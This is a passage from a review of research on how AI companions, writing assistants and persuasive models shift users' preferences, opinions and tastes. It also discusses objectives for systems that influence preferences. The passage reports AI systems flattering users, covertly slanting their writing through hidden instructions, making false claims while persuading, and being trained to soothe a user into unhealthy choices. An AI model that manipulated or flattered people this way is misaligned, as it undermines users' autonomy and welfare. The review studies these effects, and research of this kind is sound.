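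Personalisation did affect some outcomes, sometimes by making people more wary. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them before they have built rapport. This can't explain the result for the group whose model had memory, because that model had nothing to remember on the first day. Another possible cause the researchers mention is the instructions both personalised models had on how to tailor their replies. The wording of those instructions may have mattered more than any information the models had about users.

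Akbulut and colleagues also report that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after five days with the unpersonalised model or the one with memory, but not with the survey-based one. They suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation is a guess. The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it can't show that the chatbots caused the decline.

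Several of the effects in the table, including those on willingness to take advice and on disclosure, come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for testing many outcomes, so some may be due to chance. A figure caption in the paper suggests that survey-based personalisation increased regret about sharing information and that memory made the model seem less creepy, but neither difference was statistically significant.

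### What memory did in the two trials

Memory mostly had no effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial either, although people noticed it. When asked how much the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, on a scale of 0 to 100, they gave it 84 with memory and 33 without. Memory didn't change how much they liked the model or how healthy they were. It slightly increased how much they saw the model as a friend rather than a tool, by 3 points, and how conscious AI seemed to them, by 4.5 points.

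The model's manner had a much larger effect. Relationship-seeking behaviour moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the model as a friend. People also rated relationship-seeking models 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones, even when the models had no memory. A warm captain might therefore seem to know Lena well even if the app stored nothing about her.

Akbulut and colleagues found that disclosure rose faster when the model had memory, which is the effect of memory most relevant to the feedback loop. If people tell a model more because it remembers, it has more information to use the next time. Participants didn't report deeper conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more. But after five days a model can remember at most four earlier conversations, and the trial can't show whether the rise would continue.

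### Choosing between AI and people

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured preference by asking participants to think of a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then ignored the choice and assigned them to one or the other at random. After five minutes of texting, participants said which they would choose in future. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The human listener was another participant, who had the same instructions to be supportive.

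People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally asked for a person. This is one of the few randomised tests of whether exposure changes a stated preference. However, participants were asked for their preference again straight after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

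Shi and colleagues found a similar shift over 28 days among 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Their preferences for discussing personal matters moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal. The data appear to come from a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already described. Participants talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

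The effects in the original analysis were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot, people given personal topics scored 0.06 lower than people who chose their own. Shi and colleagues' result differs, though someone can come to prefer AI for personal conversations without feeling that they need it.

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to a voice chatbot scored 0.07 to 0.11 lower on dependence than people who typed. But people also spent longer with the voice chatbots, so this adjustment removes part of whatever effect the voices had. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial has no baseline for it.

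Heavier users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Across the whole trial, participants on average became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

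### Satisfaction with human company

If people come to prefer AI for some conversations, they may also begin to enjoy human company less. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this over three weeks with 1,364 US adults. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no AI. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement matters most in those cases.

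At the end, people who had talked to the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who had talked to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). The time they spent with other people did not change relative to the neutral group. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

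Ibrahim and colleagues trace the lower satisfaction to a change in what people compared their friends with. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, although such an analysis can't prove causation. If the captain always understands Lena at once, a friend who needs the story explained twice may seem harder work than before.

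Like Kirk and colleagues' trial, this one compares two kinds of AI. The researchers asked about satisfaction and advice in the weekly surveys, but people without AI answered only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore shows that a sycophantic assistant has a different effect from a neutral one, but not whether neutral AI changes people's satisfaction. The question about advice also changed, from chatbots in general at the start to the participant's own chatbot later, so the researchers couldn't measure a simple before-and-after change.

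The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the effects didn't depend on personalisation. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best. Letting users choose how a chatbot behaves may therefore not protect them from a chatbot that makes other people seem less satisfying.

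### What people do when nobody is paying them

Most of these results depend on what people say they want. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also looked at what participants did after the payments stopped. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 22% had kept using the app after the trial, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

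This is evidence against the idea that companion apps are unusually habit-forming for everyone. But the trial recruited people who hadn't necessarily wanted a companion, and the games were already popular. A few people can also become attached even when the average is low. Six of the 65 people in the Replika group were still using it at follow-up.

Using Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but it seemed to make people want more company for a while. On a five-point scale, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game group 1.46. The difference was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. The researchers interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. However, they asked only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and some participants may have been thinking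 of Replika.

In these randomised trials, people used a chatbot for about a month at most. *Living with AI Companions* covers about a year and links sustained use of AI companions to lower wellbeing, through less interaction with people. The result was similar among the 331 people who were still using chatbots. A year gives slow changes time to appear, but these users chose how much to use a companion, so other changes in their lives could explain the link.

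Established users may also respond differently from the newcomers in most trials. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already had a companion talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, the participants' view of the new chatbot had moved towards their view of their own companion. A trial with such users would partly measure expectations they brought with them.

### Personalisation through context and through retraining

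The trials that tested personalisation put summaries of conversations or survey answers into the prompt. This creates a limited feedback loop, because what a person says can change later replies. But participants' ratings went to the researchers and had no effect on the model. In the mathematical models of retraining, narrowing occurs because the replies a person likes become more common, and nothing in these trials had that effect.

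PRISM-X came closest to including that step, because people tried models fine-tuned on their own ratings from two years earlier, which amounts to one turn of the loop. But the experiment took 52 minutes on average, and Kirk and colleagues didn't retrain the models on the new ratings or test whether using them had changed what anyone wanted.

The study does show that one round of training can make a model more relationship-seeking and more sycophantic. On a ten-point scale, the fine-tuned models scored 0.63 points higher than the other models for relationship-seeking and 0.50 higher for sycophancy. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either quality, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The effect of training applies to fine-tuning in general, not just to personalisation, because one of the two fine-tuned models had learned from pooled ratings.

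In the month-long trial, users at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap fell to 4 points after 20 sessions. A company that retrained its model on the early ratings could therefore overestimate how much warmth users would still enjoy a month later. Training on later ratings would reduce this error but could still favour warmer models, since they remained slightly ahead.

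Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in testing whether companions and assistants change what users want. In PRISM-X, the simulated users who held their own conversations valued relationship-seeking less than the humans did, so a model learning from them in a feedback loop would probably underestimate how strongly people are drawn to warmth.

No published trial appears to have repeatedly retrained a model on each participant's own feedback while measuring what that person wanted. Such a trial could randomly assign people to a model retrained each week on their own choices, a model retrained each week on another participant's choices, or a model that stayed the same. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of fitting the model to the individual, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of retraining alone. Four weeks may be enough to collect the data.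 The image system PAT predicted people's choices noticeably better after each person had made 31 to 60 comparisons, and three comparisons every weekday would provide 60 in that time.

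## Measuring whether feeds and writing tools change tastes and opinions

A feed or a writing tool can change what people consume, what they believe or what they like, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose Lena's video feed fills up with shipwrecks. She will probably watch more videos about them because they are there. She might also come to believe that sea travel is dangerous, or start to prefer shipwrecks to comedies. Only the last is a change of taste, and researchers can detect it by letting her choose a film outside the feed. Writing tools can also change what people write, which may not match what they think.

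Researchers often treat a change in people's writing, opinions or tastes as evidence of a change in one of the others. For example, Wei and colleagues assume that tastes drift, but the research they cite for this measured people's writing and opinions, not their tastes.

### Writing assistants with a planted opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, like the predictive text in an email program. Hidden instructions made the assistant's suggestions favourable to social media in one group and critical of it in another.

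The assistants had a large effect on what people wrote and a smaller one on what they believed. Participants who used one were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

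Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and the effect on writing was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds. But it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the suggestions opposed a participant's own view, only 30% thought they were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt bound by their answers. They found that the assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Asking users whether a system has changed their minds is therefore a poor test, because they may misremember what they used to think.

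Members of the same group later ran two more experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose AI assistant suggested text favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

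In the second experiment, the researchers added the missing baseline by recording 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while the control group didn't. As in 2023, the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may have faded within days.

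*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how suggestions can influence people who reject them. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their just-finished writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed whatever it had raised. Topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may arise because the assistant continues what the writer has already started. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Mor Naaman, who worked on all of these studies, told Science News for *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that he now turns to AI only after writing down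 his own thoughts.

### When warnings help

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science News, a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which says it can make mistakes, didn't protect people either.

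Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified items with advice from a biased AI system. In one of the three experiments, a general warning made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone, but it didn't stop them from following bad advice while the AI was giving it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

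The difference may lie in what people can do with a warning. A classification task has right answers, so someone who distrusts the AI can re-examine the item. Someone arguing with ChatGPT knows which claims came from ChatGPT. An autocomplete suggestion completes the writer's own sentence, and a general warning doesn't help them work out which ideas they would have had anyway. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the settings directly.

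### What ordinary assistants do to a text

Most companies don't deliberately put opinions into their writing tools, but the tools can still change what people seem to think. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Separate readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated both versions.

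With AI, writers came across as more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100, more confident by 7.8 and more informative by 23.4. They also seemed more hopeful and less angry. The writers could edit the AI paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. They generally disliked the idea of AI making their views look more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100. In a test with another 669 writers, a warning that AI tends to do this changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred.

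A third group of 769 writers tried two remedies for the exaggeration. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. The other was to generate several paragraphs and use reward models to pick the one readers would probably find closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Paragraphs that readers see as extreme also tend to strike them as clear and confident, so the remedy removed some of what writers liked. A company that retrained its assistant on the paragraphs writers accept could therefore bring the exaggeration back.

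Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to readers, not whether the writers came to hold the stronger view. Even so, a system that stores accepted text as a sign of what the user prefers would record an opinion stronger than the user's own. If Lena has only mild views on fishing quotas but accepts a fierce paragraph about them because she likes how it reads, the app may treat her as a campaigner.

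Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use a language model. About half of those 55 were heavy users, who had the model write much of the text. GPT-4o classified the heavy users' essays as giving a neutral answer 68.9% more often than the control group's. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

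The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, in which case the neutral answers would partly reflect their own views. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays fail to convey users' real opinions, but they judged opinions from the essays alone.

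The two studies may disagree because they gave the models different information. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position and could exaggerate it. A person who asks for an essay on money and happiness supplies no position, and the model may then write a balanced essay. If so, the direction of the distortion depends on how much of an opinion the user gives the model.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second test. They used 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three recent models and compared the results with the students' revisions. The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, nearly all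 in the same direction, and produced a kind of text that no student had written. The models' versions used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns, for example, which removed much of the personal experience.

The meaning could change even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. In the corrected version, America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", so the student's objection became one about timing.

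A similar change appears in expert judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who hand the job to AI may be more lenient anyway, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

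Both studies also found that AI made people's writing more alike. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, readers' impressions of the writers varied less with AI on 22 of 29 measures, partly because AI changed weak writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. These assistants had no stored profile of the user. A personalised assistant might keep people's writing distinct but make each person's writing more repetitive, much as separate retraining loops would.

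### Does a personalised message persuade more?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, found that personalisation made models little more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with it out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. On average, the treatment moved ratings 9.4 points towards the model's position.

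To personalise the conversation, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons. Others were trained on this information together with facts such as age, gender and party, or used a reward model that took it into account. The table compares the average gain from these methods with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) |
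|---|---|
| Personalising its arguments | 0.43 |
| Choosing its replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training it with ten times the computing power | 1.59 (estimate) |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing its replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The reward model predicted which of at least 12 replies would change the person's mind most, much as Chai's had predicted which reply would keep a user talking. It helped open models far more than commercial ones, for which it worked only slightly better than personalisation. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For instance, the newer version of GPT-4o made noticeably more false claims than the older one.

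A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original shift. This is better evidence of lasting change than the autocomplete experiments provide, although it concerns political opinions rather than tastes.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion about personalisation in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In four studies with 1,788 participants, they had versions of GPT write messages for people with particular personalities, political views or moral values. One message advertised an iPhone to "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The more extraverted people were, the more effective they found that advertisement compared with one written for reserved people. Matching also worked for openness to new experience, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements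 to personality types didn't noticeably weaken the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved, while Matz and colleagues mostly asked how persuasive a message seemed. An extravert may enjoy a lively iPhone advertisement without wanting the phone. Matz and colleagues also asked how much people would pay, which is closer to measuring what they want. In one study, where each person saw several advertisements, people one standard deviation higher in extraversion would pay $33 more after seeing the extraverted advertisement. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only one version of the iPhone advertisement and one political speech. They still rated matched messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay or donate.

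The comparisons differed too. In most of Matz and colleagues' tests, the alternative to a matched message was one written for a different kind of person, which might put people off. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with ordinary ones, in which the model can still adapt once someone explains what they think. An advertisement can't adapt in this way, so a profile can improve it more. Topic may also matter, since people probably hold firmer views on immigration than on phones.

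Another possibility is that Hackenburg and colleagues used the wrong information about people. The two groups had already argued about this after an earlier experiment, in which Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to ten facts such as age and party. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the messages were barely tailored and that personality would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that the messages were barely tailored, but answer that the facts they used strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can obtain them. They also point out that they measured attitude change directly, unlike several studies cited against them.

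In one of those studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, two samples of 440 and 804 people found real political advertisements more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. The outcome was again a rating. These studies give fairly good evidence that people rate matched messages more highly, but much weaker evidence that matching changes what they believe or will pay for. Using a personality profile might still be more effective in a long conversation, and newer models may use profiles better than the 2025 models did.

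### From selected posts to generated ones

A recommendation feed affects consumption most directly, because people can watch only what they find. It may have much less effect on belief. Experiments in 2025 with YouTube-style recommendations found that short exposure caused limited polarisation. Short experiments can't rule out a slow effect. Polarisation is also a measure of opinion, so it could miss even a complete change in someone's taste in videos if their politics stayed the same.

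Comparing text that people wrote with text that AI wrote for them helps to show how far such results might apply to generated content. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from their main study to 7,996 new readers. The AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the writers' own versions did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and there was no detectable difference where it had changed them little. In a game with real money, another 802 readers also trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more. A feed of generated posts might therefore persuade people a little more than a similar feed of human posts.

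The second comparison is between reading and taking part. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the interaction made the difference. Williams-Ceci similarly found that autocomplete shifted opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. Feed experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to Meta's Vibes, where people watch finished clips, but they may underestimate how much the captain could change Lena's opinions by talking to her.

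Neither comparison involved taste, and a few sessions with existing videos can't reproduce a generator's endless supply of one style.

### An experiment on taste

The experiments on writing and persuasion measured what people wrote, how others saw them, what they believed or how they rated a message. None compared people's choices of pictures, music or stories before and after weeks of using a personalised generator. The image studies on PAT and REBECA predicted or matched people's existing tastes, so they don't show whether the generated images would change those tastes.

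*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to the right method, although it studies perception rather than taste. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and only then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Because participants always answered first, the researchers could track their initial judgements separately, and these became more biased as participants worked with the AI. Seeing faces as sadder is different from liking sad faces, but a taste experiment could likewise record what people choose before the system can influence the choice.

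Such an experiment could begin by asking people to choose between pairs of pictures by human artists, in a range of styles. They would then spend ten minutes a day for eight weeks with an image generator, in one of three random groups adapted from the retraining trial proposed for companions:

| Group | What the generator shows | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Own taste | Images from a model retrained each week on the person's own choices | Whether a personalised loop strengthens a taste |
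| Someone else's taste | Images from a model retrained on another participant's choices | Whether exposure creates a taste the person didn't have |
| Varied | An even mix of styles | Whether tastes change with any regular use |

The varied group is necessary because regular use may change people whatever they see, as the advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues suggested.

After eight weeks, and once more a month later, everyone would again choose between pairs of human-made pictures, away from the generator. The pictures would have to be new, since people may pick one just because they recognise it. People who had stopped using the generator would take the test too. The researchers could let each person keep a print of one picture they had picked, so that the choices have a real consequence.

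The competing theories predict different results. In the two-style example, 20 rounds of drift raised the preferred style's share of choices from 55% to 69%. If people get bored, that share should fall instead. The second group could show whether people come to like a style they disliked, as Wei and colleagues' equation implies, or dislike it more, as Dean and Morgenstern's implies.

If the share of choices going to a style typically varies by 20 percentage points from person to person, 300 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The same design would work for songs or short stories, although people would get through fewer of them in ten minutes.

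## Deciding whether a change in preferences is acceptable

If an eight-week experiment found that a personalised generator changes people's taste in pictures, that wouldn't show that anyone had been wronged. Teachers, friends and novels also change what people want, and people are often grateful. For example, a student might start a course bored by poetry and end it reading poems for pleasure.

Suppose a friend takes Lena to the opera. Lena dislikes the first evening, but a year later she buys her own tickets. The friend was open about what she hoped for, Lena could have refused to go again, and she now hears things in the music that she used to miss. Now suppose the captain answers warmly when Lena asks for a sad story and coolly when she asks for a comedy, until she stops asking for comedies. She may be just as happy with this change. But she never noticed the pattern, so she couldn't object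 to it, and she has learned nothing about comedy.

Two papers suggest ways to test whether a change in preferences is acceptable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, treats a value judgement as distorted if the AI has changed it in a way that doesn't reflect the user's authentic values. One example is a confident moral verdict that the user adopts without thinking it through. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power a system has over what people want, the weaker their choices are as evidence of their welfare. An operator then also needs evidence that users endorse the change on reflection, know about the influence, can contest and reverse it, and are doing well on measures that don't depend on their use of the system.

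The first test requires knowing which values are authentically Lena's, and her friend changed some of those too. The second is easier to apply because an outsider can check whether an app discloses its influence or lets users undo it. But a person's endorsement can change along with their preferences, so an assessor also has to decide whether the earlier or later endorsement counts.

### Which Alice should the assistant obey?

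Carroll and colleagues also describe a more everyday case than Bob's. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food.

Suppose a user asks her assistant not to order her burgers, then gets hungry and asks for one. An assistant that judges the new request by her initial preferences would refuse, because her first request would have been pointless if she could cancel it whenever she got hungry. But it would still refuse even if her doctor had since told her that an occasional burger is fine.

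If the assistant follows Alice's current preferences, it orders the food. This respects the person who is asking, but it means Alice can't use the assistant to hold herself to an earlier decision, as people do when they give a friend their cigarettes.

Alice's final preferences depend partly on what the assistant does. Carroll and colleagues imagine that it was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. If the assistant had refused her instead, she might have become healthier and been glad of the refusals. She would approve of how she got there in either case, so her approval can't settle which outcome the assistant should have helped to bring about.

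A fourth standard uses the preferences Alice would have had if the assistant had never existed. This removes the reward for talking her out of her worries, because doing so no longer changes the scores. But if she would have abandoned her diet within a fortnight without the assistant, the standard favours the fast food, even though she turned to the assistant for help sticking to the diet. Nobody can observe these preferences, either. A randomised trial can estimate how much an assistant changes people on average, but not what Alice would have wanted.

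### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer could give such a system. In the table, a "version" of the user means the user in any cognitive state the system's behaviour could lead to.

| Objective | What it optimises | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each action's score from the user at that moment | Turning the user into someone who gives higher scores | Later approval can outweigh the original objections, as with Bob |
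| Final reward | Every action's score from the user at the end | Anything the user comes to approve of | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every action's score from the user at the start | Holding users to old preferences, or changing them to fulfil an old wish | Lock-in, and possibly a miserable user |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores from the preferences the user would have had without the system | Whatever those preferences favour | Gives up on helping users improve on the preferences they would have had anyway |
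| Constrained real-time reward | Current scores, provided preferences develop as they would have without the system | None | Rules out helpful change, and often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The current user's score for the next action only | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Whatever those preferences favour | Somebody has to decide which preferences are correct |
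| ParetoUD | A result that every version of the user scores at least as highly as inaction | Changes that every version welcomes | One version's objection may leave inaction as the only option |

Real-time reward, which resembles what many recommender systems optimise, can even be higher for something that every version of the user opposes. Carroll and colleagues give an example whose numbers could describe flattery. In her ordinary mood, a user called Lena scores a plain reply 5 and a flattering one 0. Flattery puts her in a mood in which she scores everything 20 points higher, so a plain reply gets 25 and a flattering one 20. She prefers the plain reply by 5 points in either mood. Yet ten plain replies total 50, while nine flattering replies followed by a plain one total 185, because she scores only the first in her ordinary mood.

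ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, avoids this by never adding one version's scores to another's. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π, meaning a way for the system to behave, has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta$$

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the total score that version θ of the user would expect to give, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. "Pareto" means that among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

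This objective allows some influence. Taylor, another of the paper's invented users, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. For Bob, though, every conspiracy item lowers the original Bob's total, so the only acceptable option is to leave him alone. If one possible version of Lena would hate having an AI companion, that version could veto the captain, even if every other version loved him.

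### Whether the conclusion depends on the examples

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between being cautious, which may mean doing very little, and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are simple and use invented scores. One counterexample is still enough to show that an objective can't be trusted in every case, but it doesn't show how often the objective would fail in practice.

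The researchers also rated the behaviour each objective produced in five of their examples. Real-time reward led to clearly undesirable behaviour only in Bob's. The constrained objective and ParetoUD never did, though in Bob's example they avoided it by doing nothing. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they accept that readers may disagree.

Their most persuasive argument holds whatever the particular scores are. Bob's case is mathematically identical to that of Diana, the tired woman whom an AI trainer nudges off the couch, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that receives only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so in those people's view it will get one of them wrong.

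A critic could answer that the scores leave out relevant facts, such as whether the content is true. Carroll and colleagues reply that developers would struggle to collect every relevant fact for a system that deals with all kinds of situations. They are probably right, but the omission matters. Bob and Diana may approve equally of what they have become, even though somebody misled Bob and not Diana. A test of acceptable influence therefore has to consider how the change came about as well as how satisfied the person is afterwards.

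The failure of these eight objectives doesn't prove that every other objective would fail. The formal model can't directly express preferences about one's own preferences, such as Alice's wish not to give in to later cravings, and the researchers suggest adding a way to do so. They also point out that people help each other acceptably without a general theory of changing preferences.

### What philosophers would ask about the captain

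Imagine that after a year Lena says she loves the captain and wouldn't swap him for anyone. One question is what else she could have had. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted what they want to what they can get. The fox seems to lose nothing by going without the grapes, but only because being convinced he can't have them has made him think they are sour.

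Elster sees two problems with judging an outcome by whether it satisfies such preferences. If people could adapt to anything, every outcome would satisfy them, and the standard couldn't be used to choose between outcomes. It also seems wrong to treat the fox's contentment as sufficient. The first problem also arises in Wei and colleagues' retraining equations, where the user's taste ends up matching the output whichever reference data the operator chose. The user's final satisfaction therefore can't show which outcome is better.

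For Lena, Elster's test is whether she turned to the captain because she preferred him or because friends had come to seem out of reach. If she would lose interest in him once she had company, her love is weak evidence that the app serves her well. Not every adjustment fails the test. The fox's change of mind happens "behind his back", whereas a Buddhist may deliberately try to want less. If Lena had decided to give up dating and chosen a companion for that reason, her change would be closer to the Buddhist's.

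Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) focuses instead on what people want to want. An unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes the craving would stop, while a willing addict is glad of the same craving. By this test, Lena's love is her own if she wants to go on loving the captain, but not if she keeps deleting the app and then giving in.

However, the captain could change both what she wants and what she wants to want, for example by telling her every evening how precious their bond is. Carroll and colleagues describe the economist David George's reply that most changes affect only what people want. Even when what people want to want changes too, he argues, they can still judge the result unless the two change together. A companion that constantly discusses the relationship may well change them together, so Frankfurt's test is least reliable for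 the most attached users.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case much like Alice's. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit land signs a document that will give it to the peasants unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

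Parfit also argued, as Carroll and colleagues explain, that people can't judge their lives from outside time, because they make every judgement at a particular moment. In January, Lena would have laughed at the idea of loving a chatbot, and in December she loves one. Neither judgement has authority just because it came first or last. The operator therefore can't defend the app merely by pointing out that Lena is satisfied now, though this argument doesn't settle what the operator should do.

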